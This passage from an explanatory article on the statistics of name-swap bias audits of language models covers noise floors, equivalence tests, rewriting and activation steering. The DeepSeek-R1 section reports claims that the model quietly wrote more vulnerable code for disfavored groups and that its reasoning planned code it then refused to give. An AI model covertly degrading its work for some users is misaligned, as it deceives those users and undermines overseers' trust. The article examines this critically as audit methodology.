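The last effect arises because the scenarios are also a sample. Using the same scenarios for both groups cancels out the tendency of some scenarios to get high or low ratings whichever group is named, but the gap between groups may still differ from one scenario to the next. Only more scenarios can average out that variation. Even the audit with 1.9 billion data points used only about 1,000 template sentences per task.

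Young and Matthews' first study shows both problems. It used two names per group, and Google's Gemma 3 rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of White men, by 0.03 to 0.12 points. Most of the difference came from one White man's name, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than Baker's but only 0.010 higher than those of Todd Walsh, the other White man. If Baker had been the only White man in the audit, it would have seemed to show that the model underrated White men's pain relative to everyone else's.

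One of the 16 names had to rank last, and Young and Matthews did not formally test whether Baker's score was unusual. They treat the explanation as a hypothesis. All seven comparisons used the same two reference names, so one low score could shift all of them together, and the agreement among them added little evidence.

The study also had only six medical cases. Gemma's largest gap was 0.117 points, for Hispanic women. Treating the 60 pairs of answers as independent gave a 95% interval of 0.05–0.20. When Young and Matthews treated each case as one observation, the interval widened to 0.00–0.28. With six cases, the smallest p-value their test could produce was 0.031, or about 0.22 after correction for seven comparisons. Their second study therefore added 50 clinician-written cases and treated each case as one observation throughout.

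### When one group's evaluations vary more

Even with enough names and scenarios, a yes-or-no decision can show a gap between two groups that get the same average evaluation. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised this objection to audits of employers in 1993.

Suppose a model's underlying evaluations average 0 for each of two groups, with a standard deviation of 1 for group A and 1.5 for group B. An applicant passes if their evaluation exceeds a cutoff.

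| Cutoff | Group A passes | Group B passes | Apparent favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 16% | 25% | B |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | Neither |
| −1 | 84% | 75% | A |

If a model gives two groups the same average evaluation but its evaluations of one group vary more, that group will have more unusually good and unusually bad evaluations. It will therefore pass more often than the other group when the cutoff is high and fail more often when the cutoff is low, so which group the model appears to favor depends on the cutoff.

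In audits of employers, the variation comes from what a résumé leaves out. If a résumé looks too weak, an employer will offer an interview only if the missing information might be very good. An employer who believes that unseen ability varies more in one group will therefore favor that group when the résumés are weak and the other group when they are strong. Auditors rarely know how their invented résumés compare with those the employer usually gets, so they can't tell the direction of the bias.

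Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, proposed a correction. Let q be the quality of the résumé, c the cutoff, γ the amount that discrimination adds to or subtracts from a group's evaluation, and σ the standard deviation for that group. The share that passes is

Φ[(q + γ − c)/σ],

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With résumés of only one quality, an auditor can't separate γ from σ. With two or more, the effect of quality reveals σ, because a better résumé makes less difference to the pass rate of a group whose evaluations vary more.

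Suppose the résumés in the example start one unit below the cutoff and then improve by one unit. Group A's pass rate rises from 16% to 50%, a change of 1 in the argument of Φ. Group B's rises from 25% to 50%, a change of 0.67. The ratio of these changes, 1/0.67 = 1.5, equals the ratio of the standard deviations. After rescaling, the two groups match at both levels of quality, so γ is zero.

The correction assumes that a better résumé adds the same amount to the underlying evaluation in both groups. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, better résumés raised callback rates from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. Neumark interprets the difference as a sign that unseen qualities vary more among Black applicants. On that reading, discrimination lowered callback rates by 5.4 to 8.6 percentage points, more than the raw gap of about 3 points. But employers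 may instead have given Black applicants less credit for the same qualifications, which would violate the assumption. The estimates are also imprecise, with standard errors of about 4 points, and the difference in variability was not statistically significant.

Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to ten studies. All 13 estimates from labor markets had shown discrimination, but only six still did after the correction. All seven estimates from housing markets still showed discrimination. In the labor market estimate for Turkish names in Belgium, a callback gap of 8.2 percentage points disappeared.

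The drop from 13 to six overstates the loss of evidence, because the corrected estimates are less precise. For Pakistani and Greek names in Canada, the estimated penalty remained large but was no longer significant. In a Malaysian study, the correction turned a penalty against Malay applicants into an advantage, but it also implied that their unseen qualities varied only about a ninth as much as those of Chinese applicants. A ratio that extreme may mean the correction's assumptions failed.

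Auditors of language models can often avoid those assumptions. If they can read the log-odds behind a decision or ask for a rating, they can compare each group's average and spread directly. If they see only decisions, they can vary application quality and check whether the favored group changes. A model's evaluations could vary more for one group if, for instance, it reacted erratically to rare names.

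Neumark regards a gap that comes only from unequal variance as an artifact of testing a narrow range of applicants. That is correct for claims about how a model rates two groups. But if most of a company's real applicants also fall below the cutoff, the less variable group will get fewer interviews. An auditor of that company's tool should use applications of realistic quality and report pass rates along with average evaluations.

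### Noise floors

A run-to-run noise floor is the difference between outputs when the same prompt is run more than once. It is a less demanding test than a paraphrase baseline, but an auditor needs it to interpret a small effect.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, measured a noise floor in an audit of synthetic survey respondents. They had 37 models answer a 68-item questionnaire about work as if they were 100 real Lithuanian employees. They swapped the employee's gender, education or role (manager or not) and calculated the paired effect size, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. To find the floor, they ran 30 of the profiles 20 times each without changing anything, which gave an average paired effect size of about 0.09 for a sample of 100.

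| Swap | Average paired effect size | Average shift, in standard deviations of human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| Education | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Gender | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| None (noise floor) | 0.09 | |

The role and education effects are far above the floor. The gender effect is about twice the floor on average, but seven of the 37 models fell below it. The floor of 0.09 is an average, so a single model can exceed it by chance. The floor also depends on sample size. Chance alone gives an average of about 0.08 with 100 pairs and would give 0.04 with 400, so auditors can't use a floor from a study of a different size.

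The two columns also measure different things. A model that shifts every answer by nearly the same tiny amount gets a large paired effect size because the changes hardly vary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest paired effect size for gender, at 0.40, but its answers moved by only a tenth of a human standard deviation. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore recommend reporting the shift in human standard deviations.

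The real employees showed no significant gender differences, which is only weak evidence against the gender effect, though the researchers cite it when they say the human data don't support that effect. With a human sample of 263, they could reliably detect a difference in the typical group comparison only if it was at least 0.45 standard deviations, more than seven times the models' average shift.

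A noise floor can mislead when it is measured with different random draws but the changed prompts are compared using the same draws. Many models accept a seed, a number that fixes those draws. Young and Matthews ran identical prompts with different seeds, and Ministral 3 changed its decision about a strong opioid in 17.1% of pairs. When they changed the patient's stated race or sex but kept the seed, the decision changed in only 7.6% of pairs, so it could seem that changing the patient made the model more consistent. When they changed both the patient and the seed, the figure was 18.8%, close to the 17.1% floor. Sharing a seed is still useful for estimating a signed difference, because it can remove some of the noise from each pair.

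### Power and equivalence

Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. Auditors conventionally aim for 80%, which at the 5% significance level requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. In the example with five names per group, the smallest reliably detectable gap is about 0.53 points, and with 50 names it is about 0.18.

Correcting for multiple tests raises the smallest effect a study can detect. For the swaps in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, the smallest detectable paired effect rose from 0.28 for a single test to 0.50 after Holm's correction. The average gender effect of 0.17 is below both, so they treat it as a sign of direction and not as an established result for any one model or scale. They fixed their analysis plan before querying any model, but they list effects of 0.59 for education and 0.12 for gender in their power analysis and report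 0.70 and 0.17 in their results. Both pairs lead to the same conclusion about power.

An equivalence test can tell a tiny effect from an audit that was too small to find one. It combines two one-sided tests, one against an effect above the preset margin and one against an effect below its negative. This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval, roughly

estimate ± 1.645 × standard error,

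lies entirely inside the margin. With a margin of 0.10, an estimated gap of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.03 give an interval from −0.03 to 0.07, so the gap is small enough to ignore. With a standard error of 0.19, the interval runs from −0.29 to 0.33. The audit has then found neither a difference nor equivalence.

How much such a test can show depends on the margin. Young and Matthews first used one point on the ten-point pain scale, half the change that research on patients with chronic pain treats as clinically important. They acknowledge that this margin is generous, since it is based on changes within one patient rather than differences between groups, so they also tried tighter ones. On the 50 clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point.

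A statistically significant difference can still pass if it is small enough. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain 0.147 points higher than White men's, and the difference remained significant after Holm's correction within its set of seven tests. But the whole 95% interval (0.067 to 0.227) was inside the quarter-point margin, so even if the difference is real, it is too small to matter much to a patient.

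The evidence on opioids is weaker. On the same cases, 229 of the 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid were equivalent to zero within 10 percentage points, but only 170 were equivalent within 5 points. For high doses, the counts were 222 and 118. Nine of the 17 configurations also offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so their offer rate for another patient could be at most 5 points higher. The expert's reference answer was to offer an opioid in all 50 cases, so the audit couldn't test whether models refuse some patients more readily when refusal is correct.

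## A standard for causal claims from swap audits

An auditor can find a gap that remains after every statistical correction and still explain it wrongly. If a model refuses legal questions about Chad more often than the same questions about Kenya, the cause could be the two countries' laws, the amount of training text about each or the wording of the prompts. An auditor can separate these explanations only by planning for them before collecting the answers.

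### Eight steps

1. *State the claim and the estimand.* Write down the sentence that the audit should support, then the quantity that would support it. "The model refuses more questions about Chad" needs a signed difference in refusal rates. "The model is unusually sensitive to the country" needs a comparison of unsigned changes.

2. *Decide what the entity may legitimately change.* List the facts that differ between the entities and that a correct answer depends on. Tenancy law may change the advice about a deposit, but it rarely justifies refusing to discuss deposits at all. Drop any question for which nobody on the team knows the right answer.

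3. *Choose several cues and many entities.* A claim about a group needs cues with different side associations, such as names, labels and dialect. A claim about poor countries needs many poor countries, not just many prompts.

4. *Check familiarity and naturalness.* Ask the model factual questions about each entity, count the tokens in its name, and have people rate how natural and believable each version of the prompt sounds.

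5. *Add negative and positive controls.* These include repeated runs, a paraphrase baseline and a planted effect. The planted effect should be about as large as the smallest difference that would matter.

6. *Fix the main test and the margin in advance.* Choose one main comparison, a correction for the others, a rule for counting refusals and the largest difference that would be too small to matter.

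7. *Vary the format and context.* Use the format of the real product and realistic detail, since Karvonen and Marks found gaps in detailed hiring prompts that simpler prompts had missed.

8. *Report effect sizes, intervals and all comparisons.* Publish the exact prompts, the model version, settings and dates, the numbers of entities, templates and runs, the result for each cue, the refusals, and every comparison, including unplanned ones.

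Not every claim needs every step.

| Step | Claim 1: the answers differ on these strings | Claim 2: they differ more than after rewording | Claim 3: the group or country causes it | Claim 4: the difference is unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and estimand | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| 2. Legitimate differences | Optional | Optional | Required | Required |
| 3. Cues and entities | Optional | Optional | Required | Same as for the causal claim |
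| 4. Familiarity and naturalness | Optional | Optional | Required | Same as for the causal claim |
| 5. Controls | Repeated runs | Paraphrase baseline | Paraphrase baseline and stated facts | Same as for the causal claim |
| 6. Main test and margin | Required for several comparisons | Required | Required | Required |
| 7. Format and context | Optional | Optional | Required to generalize | The product's own format |
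| 8. Full reporting | Required | Required | Required | Required |

The last column depends on what the auditor calls unjustified. An auditor who objects that a hiring tool penalizes the name Lakisha needs only that name and enough applications, while one who objects that it penalizes Black applicants needs several cues of race. For either claim, an auditor who reports no difference also needs a positive control and an equivalence test.

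### Rewriting a text twice

Changing some attributes of a prompt requires changing more than one word. To test how a model responds to a rude letter, an auditor usually has another model rewrite a polite one, but that model may also shorten the letter or correct its spelling. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) cancels such errors by rewriting the text a second time.

Their method rewrites the polite letter as a rude one, then rewrites the rude one as a polite one. It compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original. Both come from the same rewriter, so if it always corrects spelling, neither contains spelling mistakes.

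Let R(y) be the score for text y, and Re(y, w) a rewrite of y that has the attribute (w = 1) or lacks it (w = 0). For an original with the attribute, the usual estimate of the attribute's effect is

R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)),

while the corrected one is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

For an original text without the attribute, the corrected estimate is R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)). The estimated effect is the average over all texts.

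Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect on its score. They added typos only to reviews that started with one, and GPT-4o corrected the typos unprompted while rewriting. A reward model gave one such review a score of −7.6. Its score was −5.6 after GPT-4o removed the opening vowel, and still −5.6 after GPT-4o restored it. The usual comparison, between the original and the first rewrite, implies that the vowel lowered the score by two points, but the corrected comparison, between the two rewrites, implies no effect. Across the whole dataset, the usual estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the corrected estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

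Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must affect the score equally whether or not the text has the attribute. Rewriting a text in another dialect could easily violate the first assumption. A model that translates a letter into African American Vernacular English might add slang, then correct only the grammar when it translates back, so one of the two letters would contain slang that the writer never used.

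The method also does not separate bundled cues. Changing Emily to Lakisha and back introduces no editing errors to cancel, and Lakisha still suggests a different class background as well as a different race.

### Editing the model's internal state

For some swaps, even a careful rewriter can't produce a sensible text. *CausaLM* (2020) gives the example of an article about a politician. The politician affects which topics the article covers, so replacing only the name leaves an odd text, and replacing the topics too changes much more than the name. *CausaLM* instead changes the language model's internal representation of the text.

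*A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) describes two common ways to change a model's representation of a text. Erasure removes the part of the representation that encodes a concept such as gender. Steering pushes the representation toward another class, for example from male to female. Saillenfest (2026) explains in *MUtE* that erasure is meant to make the concept impossible to predict from the representation while preserving as much unrelated information as possible.

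Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, used steering in a mortgage audit. They gave Google's Gemma-3-12B model 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. It approved 27.27% of those with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The researchers then calculated μ, the average difference between the model's internal states for the two names in a pair, and added a multiple of it to the state h at a chosen layer:

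h′ = h + αμ.

With α at 40, adding μ in certain middle layers turned almost all of 32 approvals for applicants with White names into denials. Subtracting μ for applicants with Black names had much less effect. In a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann calculated μ from pairs of same-race names, and those directions changed far fewer decisions.

They conclude that the model retains racial information that can affect its decisions even when its outputs look fair. The experiment supports the claim that this information can affect decisions, but α = 40 is 40 times the average difference that real names produce, and swapping real names changed almost nothing. The placebo is also weaker than it looks, because the same-race directions were much shorter, so multiplying them by the same α made a smaller change. A better placebo would scale them to the same length.

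An auditor who edits a concept assumes that the edit changes nothing else, but several findings cast doubt on this. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) reports that edits aimed at gender also altered unrelated completions. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) kept the edit fixed but rearranged the answer options, and on one dataset the edit's effect followed the answer's original position more than its meaning. An auditor who steers a model between "A" for approval and "B" for denial should therefore repeat the test with the letters swapped.

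Erasure can also leave part of a disparity in place. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) suppressed a gender direction in models that recommend books and films, and concluded that this direction was not the only source of the differences in their recommendations. Internal edits can help show how a model could produce a gap, but the size of the gap has to be measured on real inputs.

### An invented audit of legal information

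Suppose an auditor asks a model several hundred everyday legal questions about country A and then about country B. The auditor chooses questions on which the two countries' laws agree, so one sentence can state the law for both. The outcome is whether the model refuses to answer.

| Comparison | Difference in refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Country B instead of A, law not stated | 6 points |
| Country A, question reworded | 1 point |
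| Country B instead of A, law stated | 2 points (95% interval −1 to 5) |

The auditor still needs intervals for the differences between these rows. The swap exceeds the rewording by 5 points, with an interval from about 0.8 to 9.2 if all three estimates are equally precise and independent. Under the same assumptions, stating the law reduces the gap by 4 points, with an interval from about −0.2 to 8.2, so that reduction could be due to chance. Using the same questions in every row would probably narrow both intervals.

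The numbers allow this conclusion:

> On these questions, the model refused 6 percentage points more often for country B than for country A, while rewording changed refusals by 1 point. When the prompt stated the relevant law, the estimated gap was 2 points, and the data are compatible with a remaining gap of anywhere from 0 to 5 points.

They do not show that the model is unbiased once it knows the law. If the auditor had set a margin of 3 points in advance, a remaining gap of 5 would be too large to ignore. If the estimate stayed at 2 points, an equivalence test would need about six times as many questions to rule out a gap above 3.

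The auditor also can't attribute any reduction to the law before running a negative control, such as a prompt that quotes an irrelevant law of the same length.

Counting only refusals can also miss differences in the answers. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), two models never refused a user of any identity, but GPT-4 hedged more with younger men. The auditor should also score whether each answer is complete.

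### DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. The report describes the study's design in some detail, which makes it a good test of the procedure even though DeepSeek has since released newer models.

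For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks. It told the model that it was a coding assistant, then added a context ("for an industrial control system"), a place or group ("based in Tibet"), or both. CrowdStrike ran each of 121 combinations five times on every task, for a total of 30,250 prompts, or 250 per combination. Another model rated how vulnerable the code was. Compared with a person's ratings of 85 answers, the model's ratings identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

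With nothing added to the prompt, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. This is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike calls "almost 50%".

**Do the answers differ?** If the baseline also comes from 250 independent answers, the 95% interval for the rise is about 1 to 16 points, and the p-value is about 0.03. Comparing 120 combinations with the baseline would produce about six p-values below 0.05 by chance, and a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0004. CrowdStrike says several of the additions had statistically significant effects, but it doesn't give the tests, the intervals or any correction for multiple comparisons.

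Tibet may not account for all of the 8.2 points, because the prompt also added an industrial control system, which might raise the rate wherever it is. In September, The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* reported a rate of about 23% for standard requests in the same research. If that was the rate for industrial control systems with no place named, Tibet accounts for only about 4 points, with an interval from −3 to 12.

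CrowdStrike probably already has the data for a better test. Its list contains 12 general contexts and nine places or groups, each counting "none" as an option, plus 13 named organizations. Since 12 × 9 + 13 = 121, it seems to have combined every general context with every place or group. That would give up to 3,000 answers mentioning Tibet and 3,000 in the same contexts with no place. Comparing them task by task would isolate the effect of the phrase "based in Tibet". The published report has no paraphrase baseline, so it can't show whether other short additions have a similar effect.

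Political sensitivity may be the cause, but Tibet is also remote, and the training text probably contains little about software companies there. Adding Bhutan to the comparison would help separate these explanations. The report also omits how often Western models wrote vulnerable code when given the same phrases.

The evidence about refusals is stronger. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, its reasoning included a description of Falun Gong as sensitive and a detailed plan for the code, but its final answer was a refusal. So many refusals make the remaining code harder to compare, because the model may have refused some kinds of task more than others.

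The earlier results also included a much larger gap. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports a 42.1% rate of flawed code for the Islamic State and refusals in 61% of cases. A gap that large is less likely to be due to chance, but many governments outside China also treat the Islamic State as a terrorist group, so the result is weak evidence of an effect specific to Chinese politics.

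**Is the difference unjustified?** This is easy to answer for Tibet, because being in Tibet is no reason to get insecure code. The argument is different for a terrorist group. If a model shouldn't help one, it should refuse openly rather than give it insecure code.

An attempt to repeat the finding failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, tested two of CrowdStrike's phrases and a control on 20 tasks, with five runs each, and found no noticeable difference. It also found none in 282 samples from a separate security test that grades code with a program instead of a language model.

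These results don't refute CrowdStrike's findings. In the first test, about 85% of the code was vulnerable even without a sensitive phrase, which left little room for the rate to rise. With 100 answers per condition, that test could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more. The team also lacked details of CrowdStrike's method and had no security background.

The published evidence therefore justifies further tests of the effect on code, but it doesn't establish that political sensitivity causes it. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests the flaws may be an accidental side effect of political training. But a policy brief by the Washington think tank FDD (2025) says the findings highlight threats of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *DeepSeek AI Generates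 Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), attributes the flaws directly to the system's use and training. CrowdStrike's experiment didn't vary intent or training.

### What official guidance asks for

American procurement rules already mention paired prompts. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told federal agencies how to buy language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Agencies that want extra assurance may ask a vendor for the results and methods of its bias tests, and the memo's example is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". The memo doesn't specify a paraphrase baseline, an interval or a margin, so a vendor could comply with a bare comparison.

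The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published more detailed but voluntary guidance. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 on choosing objectives, running tests and reporting results. NIST has also used data from 22 language models to show how random effects can help measure the uncertainty in test scores.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. It tells evaluators to define precisely, in advance, what they are measuring, and to check automated grading against human judgments. But it does not cover the interpretation of results or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and most swap audits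 are tests of that kind. It notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes something closer to a standard for swap audits. It adapts an international software-testing standard so that each test case records the prompt's intent, the surrounding conversation, the test environment and the expected fairness threshold. Recording the threshold beforehand would also satisfy part of step 6.

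### The burden of proof and a cheaper first stage

Strict standards could let real disparities go unreported. A tenants' group that finds a gap in a landlord's screening tool may have no statistician, and the company could dismiss the finding because it lacks a paraphrase baseline. Civil-rights groups want official guidance to put more weight on finding such gaps. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organizations argue that NIST's draft doesn't cover discrimination enough. They want evaluations of high-stakes systems to check whether identical inputs produce different outputs across protected classes, which is close to claim 1.

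A weak claim can justify action. A lender whose model approves fewer applicants with Black names should investigate whether the cause is race, presumed class or rare tokens, and may need to stop using the model in the meantime. The lender needs stronger evidence to say which of these is the cause.

Many of the checks, such as using more names, are easy to do. It is harder to get expert knowledge, such as knowledge of the law in 20 countries, and access to the system in use.

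An auditor can use a screening stage to save those parts for the cases that need them. Suppose ten of 200 comparisons hide a real disparity. A lenient screen that catches 90% of real disparities and wrongly flags 20% of the other comparisons would flag nine real disparities and 38 false ones. With the same data, a Bonferroni correction would find only one or two of the ten. The auditor can then run the full procedure on the 47 flagged comparisons with new prompts. If that stage detects 80% of real disparities and has a 1% false-alarm rate, about seven real disparities and fewer than one false alarm will remain.

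About four in five of the flags in this example are false, so a screening report should say that a comparison needs investigation, not that the model discriminates. It should still give the prompts, the number of comparisons and the size of each gap. Someone should also read a sample of the answers. In NFHA's housing evaluation, manual checks caught invented facts and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed.

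Screening also lets outside groups and companies share the burden of proof. An outside group can often show that answers differ, while the company has the real prompts, the logs and sometimes the probabilities behind each answer. If a screen flags a product, a regulator could require the company to run the second stage and publish the result, whatever the outcome.
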